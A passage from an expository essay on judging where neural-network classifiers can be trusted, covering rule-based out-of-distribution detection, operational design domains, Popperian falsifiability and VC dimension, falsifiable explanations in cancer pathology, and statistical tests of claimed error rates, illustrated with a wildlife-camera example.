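| Fruit | 0.9640 | 0.9819 | 0.9851 | 0.9994 |

On road signs, the rules reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs of in-domain and out-of-domain images from 0.23 to 0.15 per cent. Using several networks instead of one had already brought a larger improvement. The out-of-domain images were textures, rooms and other unrelated pictures, so this test doesn't show how the system would handle a blue stop sign or a foreign sign.

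A version that used only the rules had an AUC of 0.861 on road signs. This detector either accepts or rejects each picture, so its AUC is one half plus half the difference between the share of outsiders it rejects and the share of real signs it rejects. That difference must have been about 72 percentage points. Since the detector rejected hardly any real signs, it must have accepted about 28 per cent of the outsiders. It would have accepted only about one in 40 if the networks had responded to outsiders at random. The networks all process the same picture, so their mistakes tend to be consistent with one another. For example, the detector accepted a picture that had nothing to do with traffic as a "keep left" sign because the networks detected a blue circle, which is what that rule requires.

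The rules made the detector worse on primates. Eight networks had to agree, one for the species and seven for broader groups such as "ape". If each network classifies 98 per cent of members correctly, independently of the others, all eight are correct for only about 85 per cent. Most mistakes break a rule, so the system rejects the animal. Kirchheim and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the rejected primates had the wrong species label, compared with 19 per cent of all the primates in the test.

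Those rejections count as errors in a test of outsider detection, but they may be useful in practice. In the road-sign test, one network labelled a partly hidden sign from within the domain "keep right" with 96 per cent confidence. The other networks correctly classified it as yellow and square. Because a "keep right" sign is a blue circle, the system rejected the picture instead of accepting the wrong label.

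### Rules that allow exceptions

Strict rules suit road signs because people decided what the signs should look like. A rule that bananas are yellow has obvious exceptions, and Kirchheim and colleagues acknowledge that strict logic may be too inflexible for many real applications. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, therefore gave each rule a weight, learned from how often members obey it. The probability of a combination of reports z is then proportional to

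exp(w₁φ₁(z) + w₂φ₂(z) + …)

Here φᵢ(z) is 1 if the combination obeys rule i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the rule's weight. The rule that stop signs are eight-sided received a weight of about 4.89. If two combinations agree on every other rule, the one that breaks this rule is therefore about 133 times less probable than the one that obeys it (e⁴·⁸⁹ ≈ 133).

Weighting the rules made little difference on road signs but a large one on photographs of faces, where few rules hold without exception. On faces, strict rules alone had an AUC of 0.51, close to guessing, while weighted rules reached 0.84. The Mahalanobis method, which measures distance between features, reached 0.95, or 0.96 when combined with weighted rules. Adding strict rules to a detector based on several networks' confidence lowered its AUC from 0.83 to 0.54.

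There are no regulations for faces, so a program searched for rules. It tried 702 candidates and kept five that helped to separate faces from pictures of textures. These included "everyone is young" and "anyone who wears lipstick has grey hair". Both are false, but a false rule may still improve the score because a rule can receive a negative weight, so that breaking it counts as evidence that a picture is a face. The choice of rules also depended on the sample of pictures from outside the domain. When the program used random noise instead of textures, the rules it chose made the Mahalanobis method worse.

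The same paper tested two weaknesses of the approach on road signs. With only a few of the 43 rules in place, the weighted rules alone did barely better than guessing, and they improved steadily as the researchers added more. In the second test, the networks that predict label, colour and shape shared most of their layers, which designers often do to save computation. The AUC of the strict rules fell from 0.86 to 0.48, so the rules rejected members slightly more often than outsiders. Networks that share layers tend to make matching mistakes, and a reasoner can't detect a mistake if all the predictions are consistent with it.

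### Dividing a domain into cells

Engineers also use ontologies to describe where a whole system may operate. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) reports that many safety standards for autonomous systems were moving towards detailed descriptions of this kind. It cites a concept paper on AI from the European aviation safety agency, EASA, and the 2021 edition of SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving. SAE J3016 defines the "operational design domain" as the conditions in which a system is designed to function, which can include restrictions on surroundings, place, time of day and the kind of road. The definition is based on the system's purpose, not on the data available for training.

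*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) proposes using such a description to plan tests without looking inside the network. The ontology lists the relevant properties and divides each into a few values or ranges. Each permitted combination of these is a cell, and a set of examples is complete if it has at least one in every cell.

For the game reserve's cameras, the properties might be:

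- light: day, dusk or night
- weather: clear, rain or fog
- distance: near, medium or far
- view: clear or partly blocked

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 cells. Adding posture (standing, running or lying) gives 162, and adding four sizes of herd gives 648. With ten properties of four values each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, so 10,000 photographs could cover fewer than 1 per cent of them. Splitting each of those values in two would multiply the number of cells by 1,024. The ontology can exclude some combinations as impossible, such as an adult less than 80 centimetres tall, but it rarely excludes enough to stop this growth.

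Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend dividing the cells until the system is equally likely to fail on any case within a cell. They call the assumption that a cell meets this condition the uniformity hypothesis. Like Hume's Uniformity Principle, it can be false. Suppose the ontology omits posture and the network misses every foal that is lying down. Tests on the cell for near animals in clear daylight then give an average failure rate that describes neither these foals nor the standing zebras. Nothing in the ontology shows that posture is missing, though someone who examines the failures might notice the foals and add it.

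Each cell also needs a probability, because failures in common situations add more to the overall error rate than failures in rare ones. In an experiment with pictures of pedestrians, the developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5 per cent. Drawing test pictures evenly from all combinations of properties gave a clearly different result. The results came closer to the developer's figure when the researchers took account of how common each property was, and closer still when they included dependencies between properties, such as age and height. These probabilities are estimates about future cases, so the test again depends on induction.

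Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5 per cent to within half a percentage point in a single cell requires at least 9,326 tests, with no more than 513 failures. All 54 cells in the camera example would require 503,604 tests. They consider such numbers excessive for a whole domain and suggest concentrating on cells that are common or have uncertain results. In a project on recognising objects along railway tracks, they also generate pictures by computer simulation. This makes tests cheaper, but someone then has to establish that the network treats simulated pictures like real ones.

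### The intended domain and the reliable one

Ryan and McDermid object that descriptions of this kind reflect how people divide up the world. A network processes arrays of numbers, and the situations in which it fails may not be the ones that people find difficult. Fog is an obvious problem for human drivers, so engineers list it and test for it. They are less likely to list street art, yet one widely used network identified a painting on a building as a bus. Ryan and McDermid expect that more detailed descriptions and more data will "plug a few more holes", but may also create false confidence.

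They also mention a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system had repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost track of her path. A person walking with a bicycle is easy to describe in an ontology and clearly belongs to the domain of a car on public roads, but including this case in the ontology would not have made the network recognise her.

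Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained network to find its "actual" operating domain, and then building safeguards around the gaps. They use "domain" for the inputs that the network handles reliably, while SAE J3016 uses it for the conditions that the system is meant to handle. Safety depends on the difference between the two. An ontology can describe the intended conditions, but only evidence about the network can establish where it is reliable. Wakayama was within the intended domain of the Japanese wildlife classifiers but largely outside the domain they handled reliably.

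Engineers could use the cells proposed by Wiesbrock and Großmann to measure that difference for the properties on the list. For other properties, they would need a method that starts from the network, like the one Ryan and McDermid suggest. Ryan and McDermid's short position paper reports no experiments. They admit that they don't know how feasible the method is, and one difficulty they name is translating a network's internal numbers into terms a safety engineer can use.

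### A coast made of sea, beach and horizon

Malmö University's *When can we trust an AI system?* describes the remedy Holmberg proposes in his dissertation, a network that learns separate human concepts and then links them. Such a network would recognise a picture of a coast partly because it resembles other coasts and partly because it contains a sea, a beach and a horizon. Each of these could in turn consist of simpler elements, such as shapes and colours. Holmberg expects this to bring networks closer to deductive reasoning, but he does not claim that they would reason deductively.

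The links between concepts would still need to be correct. A rule that requires a beach would wrongly reject a rocky coast. A large lake with a sandy shore has water, a beach and a horizon, so it could pass as a coast if the network mistakes the lake for the sea. If the network learns the links from labelled pictures, Goodman's riddle applies to them as much as to the label "coast".

*COCOLogic-V2* (2026) tests whether networks learn such links, using photographs whose labels follow logical rules about which objects appear in them. Several of the tested models first detect objects or other concepts and then predict the label from these. These models mostly learned to separate positive examples from easy negative ones without learning the rules. Their accuracy on harder examples fell further as they detected concepts less reliably. Methods that search for a short program, or that give a model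 a few examples in its prompt, did better but still had trouble identifying which objects mattered.

Holmberg's example of a mushroom picker shows another limit. A mushroom that a network labels "champignon" might be a poisonous species that looks much the same. A person can consider where the mushroom grew, what it smells like and who picked it. A photograph may contain none of this information, so a network can't recover it by linking concepts it finds in the picture.

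The conclusion can depend on how the reasoner treats missing information. Suppose the ontology contains the rule that the poisonous species has white gills, and the photograph shows the mushroom only from above. A closed-world reasoner has no report of white gills, so it treats "it has white gills" as false and deduces that the mushroom isn't the poisonous species. An open-world reasoner leaves the question undecided, and the system can request a photograph from below.

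### Bills that match no formula

Landgrebe and Smith give logic a larger role. They share Holmberg's concern that a statistical model will fail on unfamiliar data without alerting the user. Their alternative is a separate system for each narrow task, with an ontology that experts write by hand. For text, it works in four steps:

1. Statistical models, including neural networks, correct spelling and analyse the grammar.
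2. A program translates the text into logical formulas, using a dictionary and rules about language.
3. Another program converts these into simpler logics that a theorem prover can handle, using general knowledge, for example about the order of events.
4. The theorem prover checks whether any of the experts' formulas for this kind of text follow from the result.

If none of the experts' formulas follows, the text doesn't fit the domain, and the system passes it to a person. The theorem prover may also run too long without an answer, because no program can settle every question the logics can express. The system then stops the prover after a fixed time and passes that text to a person too. In both cases, the system abstains because it lacks a deduction rather than because a confidence score is low.

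Landgrebe and Smith describe a system that checks bills for car window repairs. A German company used it for about 70,000 bills a year, worth more than €50 million. The system compares each line of a bill with a standard repair and subtracts items that don't match. It takes a quarter of a second, while an expert takes seven to ten minutes. Landgrebe and Smith report an error rate below 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the best human checkers, measured against the judgement of a group of experts.

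These figures need some caution because Landgrebe worked for Cognotekt, a company that develops such systems, and part of the method is proprietary. The paper also doesn't give the number of bills the system passes on to people. The error rate depends heavily on this number, since a system that passed on every difficult bill could have a very low error rate on the rest. Bills for window repairs are also unusually regular documents.

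Landgrebe and Smith argue that the logical step catches the mistakes of the statistical models before it. It can catch a mistake that produces a formula that doesn't fit the ontology. But if the first steps misread "rear window" as "side window", the result may be an acceptable formula about the wrong window. The same weakness let the unfamiliar red sign pass as a stop sign. By Rocha and colleagues' proposed criterion of exactness, the theorem prover is exact but the whole system isn't, because its answers depend on learned components.

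### Maintaining the rules, and using them

Landgrebe and Smith write that experts need to create the formulas only once, when they design the system. That can hold only while the task stays the same. If manufacturers put new sensors into windscreens, or the insurer changes its terms, someone has to revise the formulas. *DeepOnto* lists curation, evaluation and maintenance among the regular stages of work on an ontology. Networks also need new examples and further training when new kinds of sign appear.

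But an explicit rule is easier to change than a network. Kirchheim and colleagues added a rule that every picture must show a road sign, and a network that distinguishes road signs from other things, without having to retrain the other networks. The AUC rose from 0.9985 to 0.9994 on road signs, and similar additions raised it from 0.922 to 0.944 on primates and from 0.985 to 0.999 on fruit. The new networks had been trained on examples from outside the domain, so much of the improvement came from those examples.

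Adding a rule can also never turn a rejection into an acceptance. Kirchheim and colleagues conclude that a system with too many rules and concepts becomes less usable but not less safe. This is true for the mushroom picker, who only misses a meal if the system rejects an edible mushroom, but not for a car that rejects a real stop sign and drives on. The car needs a safe response to a rejection, such as slowing down.

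Rules also give reasons that people can check. In one test, the label network classified an unrelated picture as a "priority road" sign with 100 per cent confidence. The system rejected the picture because the other networks had detected a red square, and priority road signs are yellow squares. An engineer can look at the picture and see which network was wrong. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) seeks similar explanations for ordinary detectors. For example, it compares the concepts in two pictures that a classifier labels "dolphin", one of which the detector accepts and the other it rejects.

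Reading the rules can reveal problems before the system handles a difficult case. For example, the program learned from faces that only men have beards. Kirchheim and Ortmeier point out that such a rule may discriminate against people whom the training data represent poorly. But the rule is a single line, so a person can find it and delete it or lower its weight.

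## What would a falsifiable design look like?

A single photograph of a bearded woman contradicts the rule that only men have beards. Holmberg wants a design for neural networks whose claims observations could refute in a similar way. People can attach at least three kinds of claim to a trained network, and each is refuted in a different way.

| Claim about | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
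| a single prediction | this photograph shows a zebra | the animal turns out to be a horse |
| where the network works | it mislabels at most 2 per cent of daytime pictures from this camera | far more errors in a sample of such pictures |
| what the network responds to | it recognises zebras by their stripes | the label stays the same after someone edits the stripes out |

One claim can fail while another holds. For example, a network might mislabel fewer than 2 per cent of the daytime pictures but still recognise zebras by the grass they stand in.

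### Does training already refute hypotheses?

Holmberg holds that a network has no theory, so there is nothing for a failed prediction to refute. In *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, Buchholz and Raidl (2022) argue that training is a process of falsification. They treat each setting of the weights as a hypothesis, or more exactly as a huge collection of universal statements, one for each possible input, such as "anything with exactly these pixel values is a zebra".

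They find four parallels between training and science:

1. **Background knowledge.** Astronomers who test a theory of the planets take the theory of the telescope for granted. Developers likewise fix the structure of a network before training and let only the weights change.
2. **Rejection.** If new weights fit the examples better than the old ones, they replace them.
3. **Repeatable evidence.** Popper held that one stray observation doesn't refute a theory, but he never stated how much evidence does. Training uses the average loss over all examples, so a single wrong label has little influence.
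4. **Simplicity.** Popper advised scientists to replace a refuted hypothesis with the simplest one that fits the evidence. Training tends to end with small weights, many of them close to zero, even when nobody has asked for this. Researchers disagree about which measure of simplicity best describes the tendency.

The second parallel relies on a later version of Popper's idea by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that nothing falsifies a theory until a better one is available. Suppose one setting of the weights mislabels 300 of 10,000 photographs and the next mislabels 299. Both are false by Popper's original logic, since hundreds of photographs contradict each. Buchholz and Raidl accept this and describe training as rejecting hypotheses rather than disproving them.

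They also concede that scientists look for new evidence, while training repeats the same examples. They suggest that developers keep giving a network new and difficult cases.

Training a network resembles Popper's method less than it seems to. The usual training procedure computes each step from a small batch of examples and keeps the new weights even if the average loss over all the examples has gone up. It also derives the new weights from the errors on those examples, whereas Popper's scientist first guesses and then tests. In the slides for his talk *Theory is Dead! Long Live Theory!* (2023), the bioinformatician Axel Mosig likewise writes that supervised learning "is not conjecture-first learning". *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) classes current AI with the inductive view of knowledge that Popper rejected. It compares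 a network that fails on unfamiliar data to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food whenever it sees the farmer, even on the day he comes to kill it.

Buchholz and Raidl are right that a trained network makes predictions that can be refuted, but refuting one has few consequences. If a photograph labelled "zebra" shows a horse, the statement about those exact pixel values is false, but this does not affect the millions of statements about other pictures. By contrast, if a zebra foal born without stripes refutes "every zebra is striped", everyone who relied on that premise has to reconsider what they concluded from it.

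The predictions also lack a stated scope. Suppose the network labels a sofa "zebra". A critic can call this a refutation, and a defender can reply that the network was never meant for sofas. If nobody wrote down the domain beforehand, the defender can excuse any failure this way, so no observation counts against the network.

### Two measures of how easy a theory is to refute

Popper wanted to compare theories by how easily evidence could refute them. He defined the dimension of a theory as the number d such that no d observations can refute it but some set of d + 1 can. This resembles the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension from learning theory, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares the two and finds that they often differ.

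Take the theory that a straight line on a chart separates zebras from horses, with each animal placed by its height and weight. A line can separate any two points, whatever their labels. But if three points lie in a row and are labelled zebra, horse, zebra, no line can separate the horse from the zebras. Three is therefore the smallest number of observations that can refute the theory, and its Popper dimension is one less, 2. Its VC dimension is 3, because a line can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, while no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen.

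For flat boundaries in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1 but the Popper dimension stays at 2, so the gap grows with the number of measurements. Corfield and colleagues give the example of a theory that a flat boundary separates women from men by weight, height and waist size. Suppose a woman measures 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. A second woman measuring 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm would refute the theory, because the man lies halfway between the two women.

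The difference is even larger for rules based on a sine wave, which accept a point x if sin(bx) is positive. These rules have only one adjustable number, b, and Popper regarded sine waves as simple. Yet their VC dimension is infinite, because for any number of points there is some arrangement that they can label in every possible way. Corfield and colleagues write that this holds for every finite set of distinct points, which is slightly too strong. Take the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the labels accept, accept, reject, accept:

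- Accepting 1 and 2 requires b to lie between 0 and 90 degrees, ignoring full turns.
- Rejecting 3 then requires b to be more than 60 degrees.
- This puts 4b between 240 and 360 degrees, where the sine is negative, so the rule rejects 4.

Four observations can thus refute a theory whose VC dimension is infinite. Popper's measure shows whether well-chosen evidence could refute a theory. The VC dimension helps determine whether a good fit to a sample is a reason to expect a good fit to later cases, but only if they come from the same distribution. A good fit to daytime pictures therefore doesn't guarantee a good fit to pictures taken at night.

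Widening the domain can also move the two measures in opposite directions. A statement about all heavenly bodies is easier to refute than the same statement about planets, because more observations could contradict it. But a wider range of inputs also includes more sets of points that a class of rules might be able to label in every possible way, so the class's VC dimension can only stay the same or rise.

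Buchholz and Raidl add that we can learn little about large networks from their VC dimension. These networks can fit almost any labels, which should make them unreliable on new cases, yet they often do well. The measure also describes a whole class of rules rather than the particular rule that an observation would refute.

*On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension* (2013) suggests that the mismatch arises because falsification is active, with the scientist choosing which test to make, while a supervised learner passively receives examples from a fixed distribution. Procedures that let the learner pick a case and ask for its label are closer to Popper's idea, though still distant from it. If a reserve's staff put a plush zebra by the waterhole at dusk to see how the network responds, they are testing it in Popper's sense.

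### Twenty errors in 500 pictures

Suppose the makers of the reserve's network claim that it mislabels at most 2 per cent of daytime pictures from a particular camera. The reserve picks 500 such pictures at random, has people label them, and finds 20 errors. If the true error rate is exactly 2 per cent, the expected number is 10, and the probability of 20 or more is

Σ C(500, k) · 0.02ᵏ · 0.98⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 20 to 500 ≈ 0.0031

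or about 1 in 320. Here C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose which k pictures the network gets wrong. A true rate below 2 per cent would make 20 errors even less likely, so anyone who wants to keep the claim has to accept a considerable coincidence.

The result still doesn't contradict the claim, because even 500 errors would be possible, though extremely improbable, with a true rate of 2 per cent. Buchholz and Raidl note that Popper's logic, which uses universal statements, does not extend directly to claims about probability. The testers therefore need to choose a rule before they see the results, such as rejecting the claim if they find 16 or more errors. A true claim would then fail the test at most 4.7 per cent of the time.

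A false claim can also pass. If the true error rate is 3 per cent, the network makes 15 or fewer errors in about 57 per cent of such tests. If the rate is 5 per cent, it does so in only about 2 per cent. The test therefore usually detects large violations but often misses small ones, and a larger sample would make it more severe.

The daytime claim places no limit on errors at night. If three quarters of a camera's pictures are taken at night, as in the Japanese wildlife collection, a network could mislabel all of them and still satisfy the claim, with an overall error rate of about 75 per cent.

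To cover the night as well, it is better to claim an error rate of at most 2 per cent by day and at most 2 per cent by night. This rules out everything the original claim did, and more. A claim of at most 2 per cent on all pictures from the camera would limit only the average. If a quarter of the pictures show daytime and the network makes no errors at night, it can mislabel 8 per cent of the daytime pictures and still meet the target. The 20 errors in 500 would then be consistent with the claim.

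The makers also need to define "daytime" by something other than the network's performance, such as a clock or a light sensor. Otherwise they could look at a picture the network got wrong and decide that it shows dusk.

### A map that should show tumour

A network can meet its error target for the wrong reasons, so one may also want to test an explanation of what it responds to. *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models* (Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues, 2022) requires the network to produce, besides its label y, an output h that people can interpret. The paper defines an explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis that connects h with the physical sample from which the data came. In the stricter version, the network computes the label from h alone, so h can't be unrelated to the decision.

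They built such a network for bowel cancer, using 100 tissue samples with cancer and 100 without. An infrared microscope measures each point of a sample at 427 wavelengths, without any dye. The method works as follows:

1. The network receives small image patches, each labelled only "cancer" or "cancer-free". Nobody marks where the tumour is.
2. For every point in a patch, it computes an activation between 0 and 1. These numbers form a map, which is the interpretable output h.
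3. It averages the activation over the tissue and derives the label from this average.
4. Training rewards high average activation in cancer patches and low activation in cancer-free ones. It also discourages marking an entire patch as tumour.

The network should therefore learn to activate on structures that occur only in cancer samples. The researchers hypothesised that the active areas are tumour and associated tissue. Infrared imaging doesn't alter the tissue, so they could then test this on the same samples by staining them with the dyes pathologists normally use and having a pathologist mark the tumour regions.

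The network distinguished cancer from cancer-free samples with 99.1 per cent accuracy on whole slides. Schuhmacher and colleagues compared the network's map with the pathologist's marks using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The score averaged 0.63 across the 25 cancer slides in the test, with a spread of 0.18. They call this good agreement, but they name no score that would have refuted the hypothesis.

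A Dice score of 0.63 is hard to interpret without a comparison. If tumour-associated tissue covered half of a slide, a map that highlighted all the tissue would score 0.67. The active areas also consistently lay inside the regions the pathologist marked, which is more informative because a map that highlighted everything would not achieve this. But if one area lies wholly inside another, a score of 0.63 means that the smaller covers only about 46 per cent of the larger. The results therefore support the claim that active areas are tumour-associated much better than the claim that tumour-associated areas are active. The pathologist's marks were also broad, and included supporting tissue without tumour cells if such tissue doesn't occur in cancer-free samples.

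Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest a further test, which they did not carry out. Someone could cut out the active areas with a laser and sequence their DNA. If the hypothesis is right, those areas should contain more mutations than the inactive ones.

They also trained a version of the network on ordinary stained images and compared it with a common explanation tool, which shades the areas that contributed most to a trained network's label. The average Dice score was 0.66 for their network and 0.55 for the tool. But the staining was now part of the network's input, so it no longer provided a separate experiment.

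In his later talk, Mosig distinguishes degrees of falsifiability by where the correct answers come from. He calls a network weakly falsifiable if human annotators supply the answers, as in ImageNet, and strongly falsifiable if a separate experiment does, as with protein structures. An experimentally testable explanation adds a further level. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022), he hoped to use the approach to distinguish tumour subtypes that need different treatment.

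The staining experiment tests what the active areas are, but a map can also mislead readers about what the network uses. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* describes a test of this for networks that detect the spread of breast cancer. The test alters patches of tissue in the image and checks whether the prediction changes. It refuted a widely used explanation of such networks, because their "attention" maps often highlighted regions that had no direct influence on the prediction. It also showed that the networks may miss small tumours and that tissue without tumour can cause them to make errors.

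### A model made only of refutable statements

A more radical design would replace the trained predictor with a list of formal statements about the world, perhaps drafted by a language model. As in Popper's account of science, observations could remove a statement from the list by contradicting it, but could never make it more probable.

The strongest version of this idea relies on a short proof, *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (Popper and Miller, 1983). It attacks the usual measure of support, according to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h if learning e raises the probability of h. Let h be "the network is reliable at night" and e "it passes tonight's test". Suppose an engineer assigns these probabilities:

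| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Unreliable | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Before the test, the probability that the network is reliable (h) is 0.5. If the network passes (e), this probability rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so e seems to support h by 0.1.

Popper and Miller split h into two statements that together are equivalent to it, "h or e" and "h or not e". The support for h is the sum of the support for the two parts:

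- "Reliable or passes" has a probability of 0.7 before the test. The pass makes it certain, so it gains 0.3.
- "Reliable or fails" has a probability of 0.8 before the test. After a pass it can be true only if the network is reliable, so it falls to 0.6 and loses 0.2.

The part that gains probability follows from e by deduction. Popper and Miller regard the other part as everything in h that goes beyond the evidence. Its probability changes by −(1 − P(e))(1 − P(h|e)), so it falls unless P(e) or P(h|e) is 1. They conclude that all support is deductive, and that evidence never supports what goes beyond it.

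Philosophers agree about the arithmetic but dispute what it means. Richard Jeffrey, for example, denied that "h or not e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepts the division but disputes the conclusion. A statement either follows deductively from the evidence or doesn't, yet the gain of 0.3 is a matter of degree.

Eells makes the point with a second set of probabilities. Suppose another engineer suspects that networks pass this test mainly because the test pictures have leaked into the training data. She gives "reliable and fails" a probability of 0.4 and "unreliable and fails" 0.1, and leaves the other two unchanged. For her, a pass lowers the probability that the network is reliable from 0.7 to 0.6. The logical relations between the statements are the same for both engineers, and for both a pass lowers the probability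 of "reliable or fails" by 0.2. But it raises the probability of "reliable or passes" by only 0.1 for her, compared with 0.3 for the first engineer. The size of the increase must therefore depend on something other than deduction, which Eells regards as induction.

If he is right, the proof gives designers no reason to discard probabilities. Even if he is wrong, the first engineer still has to decide whether to use the network at night, and her probability that it is reliable has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. How one divides that increase doesn't affect her decision.

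A list of statements that have survived so far provides no such number. It also doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because rival statements can survive the same observations. Corfield and colleagues point out that *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* doesn't address how far one can trust the predictions of a theory that has passed its tests. People do trust astronomers' predictions of the next eclipse, and that trust needs some basis.

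### Which assumption failed?

Every kind of refutation faces the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. A prediction normally follows from a theory T only with the help of further assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on. If the prediction fails, deduction shows that at least one of T, A₁, A₂ and the rest is false, but not which.

The reserve's 20 errors refute the makers' claim only if several other things are true, and the makers could blame any of them:

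- **The labels.** If the people who checked the pictures were wrong in ten of the 20 cases, the network made only ten errors, exactly as many as one would expect at 2 per cent.
- **The sampling.** The calculation treats the 500 pictures as independent. Suppose instead that they show only 25 animals, with 20 nearly identical pictures of each. A single misjudged animal then produces 20 errors. If the network misjudges 2 per cent of animals, the chance of at least one such case is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 per cent, instead of 1 in 320.
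- **The conditions.** Someone may have replaced the lens, in which case the pictures may not come from "this camera" in the sense the makers had in mind.

The reserve can test each of these assumptions separately. A second person can relabel the pictures without seeing the network's answers, and the reserve can draw a new sample with one picture per animal. These checks need further assumptions, which may be easier to accept. Lakatos held that scientists must agree to treat some background knowledge as settled while they test something else.

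The same problem affects the tumour hypothesis. Schuhmacher and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch between the two areas to the difficulty of marking tumours, because stained images are less clear on the slides that infrared microscopy requires. They may be right, but the two images could also be misaligned, the threshold for calling a point active could be wrong, or the hypothesis itself could be false. A second pathologist working with better images could test their explanation.

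Lakatos also proposed that an assumption added to rescue a theory is acceptable if it makes the theory rule out more, but not if it only removes the contradiction. Suppose the makers reply that the 20 pictures were "out-of-distribution". If their only evidence is that the network got them wrong, the same reply could excuse any failure. If they reply instead that the network fails when raindrops cover the lens, they also predict errors on other wet days and few errors on dry ones, and the reserve can check both.

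### Finding the border before or after a failure

A stated claim about where a network works can help keep it within those limits before it makes an error. If the claim covers only daytime pictures, a light sensor can stop the network from labelling pictures taken in the dark. But the sensor enforces a limit that people have already set, as an ontology does with a longer list of conditions. If that limit is wrong, the claim can be refuted only when someone notices an error.

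Testers can look for such errors before the network goes into use. Suppose its performance gets steadily worse as the light fades, and the reserve wants to know the brightness at which the error rate passes 2 per cent. It can test the network at the middle of the brightness range, then at the middle of whichever half seems to contain that point, and keep halving. Ten steps would narrow a range of 1,024 units of brightness to a single unit, using 5,000 labelled pictures if each step uses 500. Tests near the 2 per cent point would sometimes give the wrong result, and the search also fails if performance doesn't change steadily. Many wildlife cameras switch to infrared in the dark, for example, so the network might do badly at dusk and well at midnight.

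This kind of search works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. Others are found by accident, if at all. If one daytime picture in a thousand shows a foal lying down, a random sample of 500 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such picture, and the test then can't show whether the network mislabels foals lying down.

A failure shows that the claim was too broad but not how to narrow it. Suppose the network mislabels a zebra foal lying in wet grass at noon. The makers could exclude foals, animals lying down or wet grass, and any of these exclusions would explain the failure. To choose, they need further tests, such as pictures of adult zebras lying down and of foals standing in the rain.

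Once the network is in use, a wrong label looks like a correct one until somebody compares it with the animal. The reserve could have people check 500 randomly chosen pictures every month. If a new camera raised the error rate from 2 to 5 per cent, the first full month's check would very probably reveal the increase, but by then the network would have been making the extra errors for weeks.
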